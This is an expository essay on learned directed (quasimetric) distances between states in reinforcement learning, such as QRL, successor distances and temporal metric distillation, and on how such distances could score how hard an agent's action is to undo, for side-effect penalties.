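# Learned directed distances between states as a measure of how hard an AI's action is to undo

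## What is a directed reachability distance, and what does it have to do with undoing an action?

A directed reachability distance is the number of steps an agent needs to get from one situation to another if it makes no mistakes. The distance there can differ from the distance back. For example, dropping off a ledge takes fewer steps than climbing back up. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, train neural networks to estimate these distances, mostly because an agent can use them to steer towards its goal.

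The estimates might also be useful in AI safety. After an agent acts, the distance from the new situation back to the old one measures how hard the action is to undo. If a network estimated that distance well, a designer could penalize an agent for actions that are hard to undo, or have the system flag them for a person to review.

### A world with four states

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. A *state* describes the environment at one moment in enough detail to predict what follows from any action. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. Many methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. The *value function*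 of a policy gives the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows that policy.

Take a robot in a very small building. A corridor leads to a ledge, below the ledge is a floor, and on the floor stands a vase. The world has four states:

- Corridor: the robot is at the far end of the corridor and the vase is whole.
- Ledge: the robot is at the edge and the vase is whole.
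- Floor: the robot is at the foot of the ledge and the vase is whole.
- Broken: the robot has walked into the vase, and the vase is in pieces.

The robot needs one step to get from Corridor to Ledge, and one to get back. Dropping from Ledge to Floor takes one step and climbing up again takes four. One step from Floor breaks the vase, and nothing mends it. (A stricter model would have extra states for the stages of the climb and for wherever the robot goes after the accident. Here the climb is a single move that costs four steps, and the robot stops once the vase breaks.)

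Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent for one task, while *goal-conditioned reinforcement learning* trains it to reach any goal state it is given, so the policy and the value function both take the goal as a second input. A designer could in principle train a separate value function for every goal, as *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, explains, but a single network can exploit the structure that goals tend to share.

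The usual reward in this setting is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal. Without discounting, the value of a state is then minus the number of steps to the goal, and the best achievable value, V*(s, g), is minus the fewest steps from state s to goal g. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) states that when actions have deterministic outcomes, the negated optimal value is the directed shortest-path distance from s to g. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) defines the same quantity without mentioning rewards, as the length d*(s, g) of the shortest action sequence that takes s to g. It is zero when s and g are the same state and infinite when no sequence leads from s to g.

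For the robot, the complete set of distances is:

| From | to Corridor | to Ledge | to Floor | to Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ledge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Floor | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Broken | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |

*Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) points out that when there are finitely many states and the moves between them are known, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm computes the distance between every pair exactly. This is a textbook method for finding all the shortest paths in a graph, and it doesn't need a neural network. Continuous states, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, can't all be listed in a table, so their distances have to be learned from experience.

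### Why the numbers form a quasimetric

A *metric*, the mathematician's version of ordinary distance, is the same in both directions. A *quasimetric* drops that demand and keeps the rest:

- d(x, y) ≥ 0, and d(x, x) = 0.
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality.

Quasimetrics are fairly common outside machine learning. *Classification in asymmetric spaces via sample compression* (Gottlieb and Ozeri, 2019) gives the examples of travel times on roads with one-way streets and of marching up a hill compared with marching down it. The robot's table contains infinite values, so the definition needs a small extension to allow them.

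The triangle inequality holds because going through an intermediate state is still a way to reach the destination. If the table gave 7 as the shortest distance from Floor to Corridor, it would be wrong, because the robot could climb to Ledge in four steps and walk to Corridor in one, for a total of five. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, prove the general case by contradiction in the same way. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, explain that the plans from x to z that pass through y are only some of the plans from x to z, so the best of them cannot be better than the best plan overall.

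All of this depends on the agent behaving optimally. Wang and colleagues note that the values of a suboptimal policy may not form a quasimetric. Suppose the robot has practised going from Corridor to Ledge and from Ledge to Floor, one step each, but wanders for ten steps when told to go from Corridor to Floor. Ten is more than one plus one, so the triangle inequality fails. A true quasimetric therefore describes what the best possible policy could do. If it is used to measure reversibility, a short distance back means that a short way back exists, but the agent that did the damage may not know how to take it.

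Wang and colleagues also proved a converse, that every quasimetric on a set of states is the negated optimal value function of some Markov decision process. Restricting a network to output only quasimetrics therefore doesn't exclude any answer that could be correct.

### One-way doors

Many learned distances are symmetric. A common method represents each state as a list of numbers and measures the straight-line distance between two lists, which is the same in both directions. This fails when a transition can't be reversed. In the proof by Sommer and Schilling, one action leads from s to g and no actions lead back, so d*(s, g) is 1 and d*(g, s) is infinite. A symmetric distance gives both directions the same value, so at least one must be wrong.

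How wrong? Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, work this out for an agent that crosses thin ice and may fall through for good. Write z for the state on the ice and z′ for the state after the fall. The fall takes one step, so d(z, z′) is at most 1. If the distance is symmetric, d(z′, z) is at most 1 as well. The triangle inequality then gives, for any goal,

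d(z′, goal) ≤ d(z′, z) + d(z, goal) ≤ 1 + d(z, goal).

Under a symmetric distance, falling through the ice therefore adds at most one step to the agent's distance from its goal, even though the agent can no longer reach it. Similarly, the robot can break the vase in one step, so a symmetric distance that reflects this puts the shards one step away from a whole vase.

The error can make a planner fail more often. Chowdhury and colleagues built a planner that predicts eight possible futures for each candidate plan and favors plans with a short expected time to the goal. They ran it on four simulated tasks with hazards such as thin ice and a patch that can break a robot arm. The planner succeeded 88.9% of the time on average with a learned asymmetric distance and 61.1% with a symmetric one, which was no better than the 61.9% it achieved with plain distance between the network's internal representations.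 The network learned from recorded episodes without being told which outcomes were failures. No episode led back out of a fall, so nothing in training limited how large the learned distance for that return could grow.

This is good evidence that direction matters and that a network can learn it from data, but only indirect evidence about side effects. The planner avoids the ice because a fall would stop it from reaching its own goal. Breaking a vase wouldn't stop the robot from reaching any goal it has been given, so a planner that uses only the distance to its goal would walk straight through the vase.

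### Reading off the way back

The proposal is to look behind as well. After an action takes the agent from s to s′, read off d(s′, s), the *return distance*. Compare three of the robot's moves on its way to the vase. Each takes one step, so the distance forward cannot tell them apart:

| Action | Distance forward | Return distance |
|---|---|---|
| Walk from Corridor to Ledge | 1 | 1 |
| Drop from Ledge to Floor | 1 | 4 |
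| Walk into the vase | 1 | ∞ |

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a suite of small test worlds from DeepMind, suggested taking a desirable past state, such as the starting state, and defining side effects as "the cost of returning to that state". It also suggested a "reversibility regularizer", a term in training that discourages irreversible actions, but left the details to further research. One of those details is which past state to measure the return to, and this choice has a large effect on how a penalized agent behaves.

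A state is a full description of the environment, so returning to the same place is not enough to return to the same state. If the description includes the charge in the robot's battery and there is no charger, even a short trip down the corridor has an infinite return distance, because the robot can never get back to where it started with as much charge as it had before. Someone therefore has to decide which differences between states count when judging whether an action has been undone.

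Chance is the other complication. Steccanella and colleagues define their minimum action distance as the earliest step at which the target state has any probability above zero, which makes it a lower bound on the steps an agent will need. They count this as a strength because small changes in the probabilities don't change the distance. For judging whether an action can be undone, it looks more like a weakness. If the broken vase had a one-in-a-million chance at each step of being perfectly restored by a passer-by, its minimum action distance back to being whole would be 1, the same as for a walk along the corridor. The expected number of steps would be a million, which sounds about right, but the expectation becomes infinite if there is any chance of never getting back.

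Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a quantity that copes with both cases. Their *reachability* of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over whatever chance is involved. It equals 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if y is out of reach forever. Where outcomes are certain, R is simply γ raised to the power d*(x, y), so it carries the same information squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9, the way back has reachability 0.9 after the walk, about 0.66 after the drop and 0 after the breakage. The passer-by raises that last figure to roughly nine in a million.

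### The vase and the omelette

A *side effect* is a change to the environment that the task did not require. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would also have to account for the furniture and the people. Leike and colleagues judged that writing down every such constraint is laborious, brittle and unlikely to scale. A single general measure of side effects is therefore appealing, and reversibility is one candidate.

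But some tasks require irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues compare two cases. In one, an agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Neither a broken vase nor broken eggs can be restored, but the agent can avoid breaking the vase by taking a slightly longer path.

A flat ban on irreversible actions would forbid making an omelette even when someone wants one. Roughly similar bans have been used in safe exploration, the effort to keep an agent out of trouble while it is still learning. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) allowed only policies that keep the ability to return to a home state with a chosen probability. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained a second policy to reset the environment and used it to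 block any action after which a reset looked too unlikely.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty, which the designer weights and subtracts from the task reward. The reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, but the reward for saving a second or two does not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. Return distance is infinite in both cases, so the distinction depends on the size of the task reward, which the designer still has to get right.

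The penalty must also be finite, because subtracting an infinite distance from any reward amounts to a ban again. This is a good reason to use something like R, or a network whose outputs level off at some large number. A graded measure also takes the ledge into account. Leike and colleagues wanted agents to avoid effects that are "irreversible or difficult to reverse", and a rule that checks only whether a way back exists would treat the four-step climb the same as the walk down the corridor.

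## How are such distances learned from experience?

Methods learn these distances from recordings of the states that one or more agents passed through, usually along with the agents' actions. A recorded trip from one state to another gives only an upper limit on the distance from the first to the second, because a shorter route may exist. Most pairs of states never appear on the same trip, so the recordings contain no direct evidence about them. The methods differ mainly in how they account for possible shorter routes and how they estimate distances between states that no recorded trip connects.

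### Pulling the chain tight

Wang and colleagues call their method Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning, or QRL. It considers only functions that are quasimetrics, and among these it looks for the one that spreads the states out the most without making any recorded step longer than it really was:

- maximize the average of d(s, g) over randomly chosen pairs of states s and g,
- subject to d(s, s′) ≤ c for every recorded step from s to s′ that cost c.

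With the usual reward of −1 per step, c is 1.

Wang and colleagues explain why maximizing distances can find shortest paths by imagining two objects joined by several chains. If someone pulls the objects apart, the shortest chain goes taut first and stops them, so the largest possible gap is the length of that chain. The argument requires links that don't stretch, which the limit on each recorded step ensures. It also requires the triangle inequality, which keeps the gap from exceeding the combined length of the links.

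For the robot with the vase, a full set of recordings gives five upper limits on distance: 1 from Corridor to Ledge, 1 from Ledge to Corridor, 1 from Ledge to Floor, 4 from Floor back up to Ledge, and 1 from Floor to Broken. The triangle inequality extends these limits to pairs with no direct step between them. Corridor to Floor can be at most 1 + 1 = 2, and Floor to Corridor at most 4 + 1 = 5. Maximization then raises every distance to its lowest limit. All the distances can reach their lowest limits at once because the true distances are a quasimetric that satisfies every limit. The resulting values are the finite entries in the robot's distance table.

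No recorded step leads out of Broken, so nothing limits the distance from Broken to any other state, and training keeps increasing it. This is the right behavior for a broken vase. But if the robot dropped off the ledge many times during the recordings and never tried to climb back, nothing limits the distance from Floor to Ledge either. The drop then looks as irreversible as the breakage, because QRL doesn't distinguish a return that is impossible from one that nobody recorded.

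Wang and colleagues prove two results about when QRL finds the true distances. If the search can range over every quasimetric, and the recordings cover the environment well enough, the learned distance equals the best policy's cost for essentially every pair of states that the sampling can produce. The second result allows for imperfect networks by assuming a family of networks that can approximate any quasimetric and letting the learned distance across each recorded step exceed the step's cost by a small amount ε. The learned distance is then within √ε of (1 + ε) times the true one, except with a probability of order √ε times the average true distance.

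Both results assume that actions have deterministic outcomes. The second also becomes uninformative when some pairs of states have no route between them, because the average true distance is then infinite. The theory therefore covers the drop and the climb, where a route back exists, but not the broken vase, where none does.

In practice the limits are softer still. The implementation adjusts a weight λ during training, raising it when recorded steps come out too long and lowering it when they don't:

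min over d, max over λ ≥ 0 of: −E[φ(d(s, g))] + λ · (E[max(0, d(s, s′) − c)²] − ε²).

The second expectation is an average over recorded steps, so the network can overestimate the length of a step that is rare in the data with little effect on that average. The function φ gives less weight to distances that are already large. Wang and colleagues added it because plain maximization inflated the weights in the network's last layers, and λ had to keep rising to match. But φ has a side effect when measuring irreversibility, because an impossible return gets a large finite distance that depends partly on φ and on how long training lasted.

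Quasimetric networks are hard to combine with standard algorithms, most of which use *temporal-difference learning*. This method repeatedly moves the estimate for a state towards the reward plus the estimate for the next state. On the way to the best policy's values, it passes through the values of worse policies, which need not obey the triangle inequality. A network that can output only quasimetrics can't represent values that violate it. Wang and colleagues designed a new objective because, they note, earlier attempts at this combination brought only minor benefits or had to relax the quasimetric structure.

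### Networks that cannot break the triangle inequality

QRL depends on the triangle inequality holding for every three states. With a table of distances, a program could impose each inequality separately, but as Steccanella and colleagues point out, their number grows with the cube of the number of states. Even a toy test environment in the QRL paper, a car on a hill with a grid of 160 × 160 states, would require about 17 trillion inequalities.

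An ordinary neural network is unsuitable because it takes the two states as one long input and returns a number, with no guarantee that its outputs for (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z) satisfy the triangle inequality. Under QRL's objective, it could keep every recorded step within the limit while pushing all other pairs apart indefinitely. Training on correct distances isn't enough either. Wang and Isola (2022) proved in *On the Learning and Learnability of Quasimetrics* that a common class of learning algorithms, including unconstrained multilayer perceptrons (the plainest kind of neural network), fails to learn a quasimetric consistent with its training data. In *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (2022), they found that adding a penalty for violations of the triangle inequality helped only marginally.

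The solution is to split the network in two. An *encoder* turns each state into a list of numbers, and a fixed or nearly fixed formula, the *head*, compares two lists. If the formula obeys the triangle inequality for all lists, then the whole network obeys it, whatever the encoder has learned. A simple formula of this kind is

d(x, y) = max over i of max(0, hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y)),

where hᵢ(x) is the i-th number in the list for x. Going down along a coordinate costs something and going up is free, so the two directions can differ. The triangle inequality holds because the descent from x to z along any coordinate is at most the descent from x to y plus the descent from y to z.

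This formula is more powerful than it looks. Give each of the robot's states a list of its distances to Corridor, Ledge and Floor:

- Corridor: (0, 1, 2)
- Ledge: (1, 0, 1)
- Floor: (5, 4, 0)

From Floor to Corridor the differences are 5, 3 and −2, and the largest, 5, is the correct distance. From Corridor to Floor they are −5, −3 and 2, so the distance is 2. The same method works for any finite set of states, and Wang and Isola use it in their proof. No coordinate can give a difference larger than the true distance, because that would violate the triangle inequality, and the destination's coordinate gives the true distance exactly. The state Broken, however, would need infinite entries. Wang and Isola assume that all distances are finite, so a network has to use some large number instead.

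Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, added a symmetric term:

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ + max over i of max(0, hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y)).

Here φ (unrelated to the φ in QRL's objective) is a second learned list of numbers, and the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Liu and colleagues suspected that the symmetric term speeds up learning, because trips there and back often have much in common, and that the one-sided term makes the distances accurate. They tested the design on a square where an agent could move freely in one region but could never move down in the rest. With the symmetric term alone, the network couldn't model the distances well. They also proved that the full formula, with enough coordinates, can approximate any continuous quasimetric on a closed and bounded set of states.

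Wang and Isola noticed that the original version mistakenly squared the straight-line distance, which breaks the triangle inequality. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4. Removing the square fixed this and improved the results.

QRL uses a different head, the *Interval Quasimetric Embedding* from Wang and Isola's second paper. It arranges the numbers for each state in rows. To measure the distance from u to v, it draws an interval from u's number to v's at each position in a row where v's number is larger. It then measures the total length the intervals in that row cover, counting overlaps once. For example, if a row has u = (0, 1, 5) and v = (2, 3, 4), the intervals from u to v are 0 to 2 and 1 to 3, which together cover a length of 3. From v to u, the only interval is 4 to 5, which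 has a length of 1. The head then combines the lengths from all the rows, either by adding them or by using a mixture of their maximum and mean.

This head has at most one trainable parameter, and doubling all the numbers doubles the distance. An earlier design by the same researchers used components that could never exceed 1, so training signals faded as distances grew. The mixture version can represent any quasimetric on finitely many states exactly, provided all distances are finite. When Wang and Isola trained both versions on a large graph of web pages, the average prediction for pairs with no path between them was 118 for the sum and 90 for the mixture. The correct distance for such pairs is infinite, so a designer should give little weight to the exact size of a very large return distance.

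### When outcomes depend on luck

QRL applies its limit to every recorded step, whether the agent caused it or it happened by chance. If a passer-by mended the vase once during the recordings, QRL would limit the distance from Broken to Floor to 1. Steccanella and colleagues accordingly describe QRL as approximating the minimum action distance, which treats an outcome as reachable if it has any chance of happening.

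Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define a distance that takes probabilities into account. Imagine stopping the clock at a random moment: after each step, the process continues with probability γ and stops with probability 1 − γ. Write p(g | s) for the probability that an agent that started in s is in g when the clock stops. This depends on the agent's policy π. The *successor distance* is

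d(s, g) = min over π of log [ p(g | g) / p(g | s) ].

The quantity −log p(g | s) isn't a proper distance because it isn't zero when s and g are the same state. It is large when the agent is unlikely to turn up in g, but that depends on how long the agent stays in g as well as how easy g is to reach. The robot passes over the ledge in a moment and may stand on the floor for a long time, so at a randomly chosen time it will rarely be on the ledge, even if the ledge is easy to reach.

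To be in g when the clock stops, the agent must first reach g before the stop and then, starting from g, be there at the stop. The second part has probability p(g | g). Dividing the overall probability by p(g | g), or in logarithms subtracting the "distance" from g to itself, removes the effect of time spent lingering in g, so the result reflects only how hard g is to reach. That result is the E[γ^N] from the definition of reachability, so the successor distance is the negative logarithm of R.

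The triangle inequality still holds when outcomes are random. An agent can always head for w first and then for g, so R(s; g) is at least R(s; w) × R(w; g). Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum and reverses the inequality.

If a trip always takes exactly H steps, the successor distance is H × log(1/γ), so dividing by log(1/γ) converts it into steps. With γ = 0.9, the different ways of measuring a return compare as follows:

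| Return | Minimum action distance | Successor distance, in steps | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A climb that always takes four steps | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A one-step climb that succeeds half the time, with retries | 1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| A vase that is mended at the next step with probability one half, and otherwise never | 1 | 7.6 | ∞ |
| A vase with a one-in-a-million chance of repair at each step | 1 | 110 | 1,000,000 |

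The successor distance seems the most sensible column for judging whether an action can be undone. It stays finite when a return is possible and grows large when a return is unlikely. But it depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, the last vase would be about 920 steps away instead of 110, so choosing γ amounts to deciding how patiently to wait for a repair.

### Matching starts with futures

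Nobody hands the network the probabilities in this definition. Myers and colleagues estimate them by *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Pick a batch of recorded moments, each with its state s and action a.
2. For each one, pick a later state g from the same trip, at a random delay that follows the stopping rule above.
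3. Shuffle the later states, and train a network to work out which one belongs to which start.

The network gives each combination a score f(s, a, g). For the start (sᵢ, aᵢ), the probability it assigns to the correct future gᵢ is

exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the futures in the batch. Training raises this probability, and also the corresponding one for picking the right start for a given future. With large batches, the best possible score is log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ] plus a constant, where p(g) is how common g is as a future state in the data. Since p(g) and the constant don't depend on where the trip began, they cancel when one subtracts the score for starting in s from the score for starting in g itself. What's left is the logarithm in the successor distance.

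Myers and colleagues offer two ways to get this into a quasimetric network. In the first, they write the score as f(s, a, g) = c(g) − d(s, a, g), where d is a metric residual network and c is an ordinary network that accounts for everything that depends only on the goal. After training, they keep only d. In the second, they learn the scores with an unconstrained formula, do the subtraction, and then train a quasimetric network to match the result.

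The definition takes the minimum over all policies, but the futures come from recordings. The estimated probabilities therefore describe whatever policy produced the recordings, and the resulting distance is for that policy rather than the best one.

Successor distance and QRL can give very different results. Ignoring the vase, suppose the recorded robot, once on the floor, stands still at each step with probability 99% and starts the four-step climb with probability 1%. With γ at 0.9, the successor distance from the floor back to the ledge is about 27 steps. QRL, trained on the same recordings, would give a distance of 4, because a single recorded climb is enough to limit the distance to four steps.

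The best policy's distance is the more natural measure of irreversibility because it reflects whether an action can be undone. The data policy's distance reflects how readily the recorded agents did undo it. No policy can undo an action more easily than the best one, so, estimation errors aside, the data policy's distance never understates the difficulty. But a penalty based on it would also discourage harmless actions that people rarely bother to reverse, like opening a curtain.

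### From the recorded policy to the best one

*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents *Temporal Metric Distillation*, a method that is meant to learn the best policy's distance while still allowing for chance. It adds two requirements to the contrastive objective. The method measures distances both from states and from state–action pairs (s, a), where the agent is in s and has committed to action a.

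- Committing to an action costs nothing: d(s, (s, a)) = 0 for every action a.
- Distances before and after an action must agree: exp(−d((s, a), g)) = γ · E[exp(−d(s′, g))], where s′ is the next state and the average is over chance.

The triangle inequality gives d(s, g) ≤ d(s, (s, a)) + d((s, a), g), and the first term on the right is zero. So the distance from s can be no greater than the distance after choosing any particular action, including the best one. If the ledge is at most four steps away once the robot has chosen to climb, then the distance from the floor to the ledge is also at most four steps, however rarely the lazy robot chose to climb in the recorded data. But the second requirement averages over the possible next states, so the distance does not assume that an action has its luckiest outcome.

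Under the second requirement, the network averages exp(−d) rather than the distance d itself. If half the outcomes of an action made the goal unreachable, averaging d would give infinity, even if the other half led straight to the goal. Myers and colleagues use a loss function whose minimum gives the average of exp(−d) from individual recorded steps.

They prove that repeatedly imposing these requirements leads to the best policy's successor distance, starting from any data policy that covers all states and actions. This is a stronger result than QRL's in one way, since it allows for random outcomes. But the training objective only approximates the procedure in the proof:

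total loss = contrastive loss + ζ · (loss for the first requirement + loss for the second).

In theory, the weight should shift from the contrastive loss to the two requirements during training, but Myers and colleagues keep ζ constant. They choose it based on how random they expect the environment to be and how much the agent will need to combine pieces of different trips. The contrastive loss keeps pulling the distances towards those of the recorded policy, so a trained network's distances probably fall somewhere between those and the ones the two requirements favour, and someone using them to score irreversibility wouldn't know exactly where.

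### Long trips

The consistency requirement applies to only one step at a time. If a goal is thousands of steps away, information about it must pass through a long series of estimates, and the errors can build up. Three recent methods deal with distant states in different ways.

Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, take longer jumps. They drop the contrastive loss and replace the next state s′ with a *waypoint* w, a state that the recorded trip reached k steps later:

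exp(−d((s, a), g)) is trained towards the average of γᵏ · exp(−d(w, g)).

The number k is random. With some probability it is 1, which recovers the one-step rule, and otherwise it can be much larger. The method also softens the requirement that committing to an action adds no distance, because enforcing it strictly can make the network map everything to zero.

These changes let the method handle simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps, but the training target counts the steps the recorded policy actually took between s and w. If the policy took ten steps to cover a distance of two, the target counts ten. The theorem is therefore weaker than the one for Temporal Metric Distillation. It guarantees that, with finitely many states and full coverage, the resulting policy is at least as good as the recorded one, but it doesn't guarantee that the distances are the shortest possible.

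Steccanella and colleagues use the step counts on each trip directly. If a trip visits sᵢ at step i and sⱼ at step j, then the distance from sᵢ to sⱼ is at most j − i, and this holds for distant states as well as neighboring ones. QRL imposes limits only on single steps. The objective of their method, MadDist, has three parts:

- a term that fits the distance to the step count, the average of (d(sᵢ, sⱼ)/(j − i) − 1)², in which the division keeps long trips from dominating;
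- a penalty whenever d(sᵢ, sⱼ) exceeds j − i, for pairs up to a chosen number of steps apart;
- a term that pushes randomly chosen pairs apart until their distance reaches a ceiling, d_max.

With the first term alone, the learned distance would reflect how long the recorded agent took, including detours. The penalty pulls the distance down towards the shortest count in the data, and the triangle inequality can shorten it further by joining parts of different trips. A variant replaces the step count j − i with the smaller of j − i and one plus the current estimate of the distance from the next state, in the style of temporal-difference learning.

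The method learns from sequences of states without rewards or actions, so it could use logs that don't record what the agent did. If a return is impossible, training stops pushing the distance up at d_max. The ceiling is then at least an explicit choice, whereas in QRL it depends on side effects of training. But the method still targets the minimum action distance, so it ignores how unlikely a lucky return is.

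Yamada and colleagues keep QRL's maximization and interval network but replace its limits on recorded steps with a constraint on the *gradient* of the distance, which describes how the distance changes when the state shifts slightly in any direction. QRL's limits apply only to the moves in the data, so the network has to extrapolate how the distance changes along all the others.

An earlier attempt along these lines, the "Eikonal" variant of QRL, required the gradient to have length 1 everywhere. This assumes that the agent can move equally fast in every direction. Every small move, and therefore every route, would then be as easy to make backwards as forwards, so the true distances would be symmetric. That makes the assumption a poor one for measuring irreversibility.

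Yamada and colleagues' method first estimates which displacements δ the agent can achieve in k steps. A car can't slide sideways, for example, but over several steps it can turn, drive forward, turn back and reverse, and so end up slightly to one side. The objective then requires that

max over achievable δ of ⟨−∇d(s, g), δ⟩ = 1,

with distances measured in units of k steps. In words, the best available k-step maneuver must bring the goal closer by exactly k steps' worth of distance. A separate term applies near walls and discourages the network from predicting progress through them.

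All of this assumes deterministic outcomes and a distance that changes smoothly. It also relies on a fairly crude linear model of the agent's movement, fitted to the recorded steps. That may be good enough for driving around a maze, but a vase breaks all at once, and a gradient can't describe such a sudden change. The distance network also takes as input only the coordinates that matter for the goal, which the designers choose in advance. If those coordinates are the robot's position, the network gives the same distances whether the vase is whole or in pieces.

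## How can a distance between states become a score for one action?

The simplest score for an action that takes the agent from s to s′ is the return distance, d(s′, s). Two variants also use the forward distance, d(s, s′). The *excess*, d(s′, s) − d(s, s′), measures how much more effort it takes to get back than to get there, and the *round trip*, d(s, s′) + d(s′, s), measures the total effort in both directions. All three compare the new state with the one just before the action, though a designer could also compare it with the state that would have followed from doing nothing.

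A fourth candidate is the probability of getting back before a deadline. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the *degree of reversibility within K steps* of an action a in state s as

φ_K(s, a) = max over policies π of P(the agent is in s again within K steps).

The action uses up the first step, so the way back must take fewer than K steps. If outcomes are certain, φ_K is either 0 or 1. With no deadline, Grinsztajn and colleagues call an action reversible if the probability is 1 and irreversible if it is 0. Krakovna and colleagues show that their reachability R, without discounting, is also the probability of ever arriving. The two measures therefore differ only in how delay affects them. With discounting, R shrinks a little with every extra step, while in φ_K all returns within the deadline count equally and later ones don't count.

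### Three actions and four scores

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them. Grinsztajn and colleagues describe a push that puts a box against a wall. The player can undo it by pushing the box left, going around, pushing it down and walking back to the starting square, which takes at least 17 moves. The table compares this push with a ten-step walk, treated as a single action, that also takes ten steps to reverse, and with a step that breaks a vase.

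| Action | Return distance | Excess | Round trip | Smallest K for which φ_K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban push | 17 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| Ten-step walk | 10 | 0 | 20 | 11 |
| Breaking a vase | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | none |

The vase is the worst under every formula, but the order of the walk and the push varies. The walk is worse than the push when scored by the round trip. It counts as harmless when scored by the excess, as does any other journey that is equally long both ways, so a robot that carried someone's wheelchair a kilometer down the road would have an excess of zero.

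The excess can also be negative. For the robot on the ledge, the drop scores 4 − 1 = 3 and the climb scores 1 − 4 = −3, so a penalty based on the excess would reward the robot for climbing. The round trip is 5 for both, because adding the two distances gives the same total whichever way the robot moves.

All three formulas rank single moves in the same order when outcomes are certain and moves have equal weights. Any such move that changes the state has a forward distance of 1, so the excess is the return distance minus one and the round trip is the return distance plus one. The choice of formula matters for longer sequences, unequal weights and random outcomes.

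The excess works especially badly when outcomes are random. Suppose each attempt by a robot has a 1% chance of causing a mishap that takes 17 moves to reverse, and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. With γ at 0.9, the successor distance forward to the mishap is about 24 steps, so the excess is 17 minus 24, or about −7. The rarer the accident, the lower the excess when it happens. The plain return distance has none of these problems and is the best default.

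Scoring moves one at a time can still exaggerate the difficulty of undoing a sequence. On open floor in Sokoban, a single push takes nine moves to undo: four to get around the box, one to push it back and four to get around it again. Five pushes in a row take 13 moves to undo, because the player still goes around the box only twice, but the five separate scores add up to 45. By the triangle inequality, separate scores never add up to less than the return distance for the whole sequence, so any error is on the cautious side.

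### Steps, money and harm

Counting steps gives every action the same weight. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, assign each action its own cost. Their example is a shopping agent that places an order. To get back to a full cart, the agent has to cancel the order, or return the item if it has shipped, and then search for the item and add it to the cart again. Both recoveries take three steps. But if returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1, recovering by cancellation costs 3 and recovering by return costs 12.

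Canonaco and colleagues tried three ways of assigning costs to actions on 1,871 actions from a set of planning benchmarks. Where they found a way back, the lowest-cost one averaged 4.5 when every action cost 1, and 17.2 when an action's cost depended on how many variables it involved. No action moved between their categories of reversibility, because positive, finite costs can't create or remove a way back. The choice of costs therefore matters for a graded score but hardly at all for testing whether an action is permanent. QRL already allows a different cost for each recorded step, so it could learn distances in money if someone supplied the prices.

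Harm is harder to include in the score. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts AI agents' actions into five classes of reversibility, points out that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, and that readers may remember a public message after its deletion. The return distance for that message is one click if the state describes only the message board, but it may be infinite if the state also describes what readers know. Neither distance measures how much the message hurt anyone. Scuffing the dust on a path is also permanent but harmless, so a designer who cares about harm needs a separate estimate of it.

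### Caps and averages

An infinite score is no use in a penalty, so the designer has to cap it. One way is to cut off all distances at some maximum. Another is to use what Krakovna and colleagues call *unreachability*, 1 − R, which can't exceed 1. The discount factor then decides how close an ordinary delay comes to a permanent loss:

| Action | 1 − R with γ = 0.9 | 1 − R with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
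| Ten-step walk | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Sokoban push | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Breaking a vase | 1 | 1 |

With γ at 0.9, a push that takes 17 moves to undo gets 83% of the penalty for breaking a vase, which seems far too much. Any cap also gives all permanent losses the same penalty. Krakovna and colleagues note that unreachability is the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has to break one gains nothing by sparing the rest.

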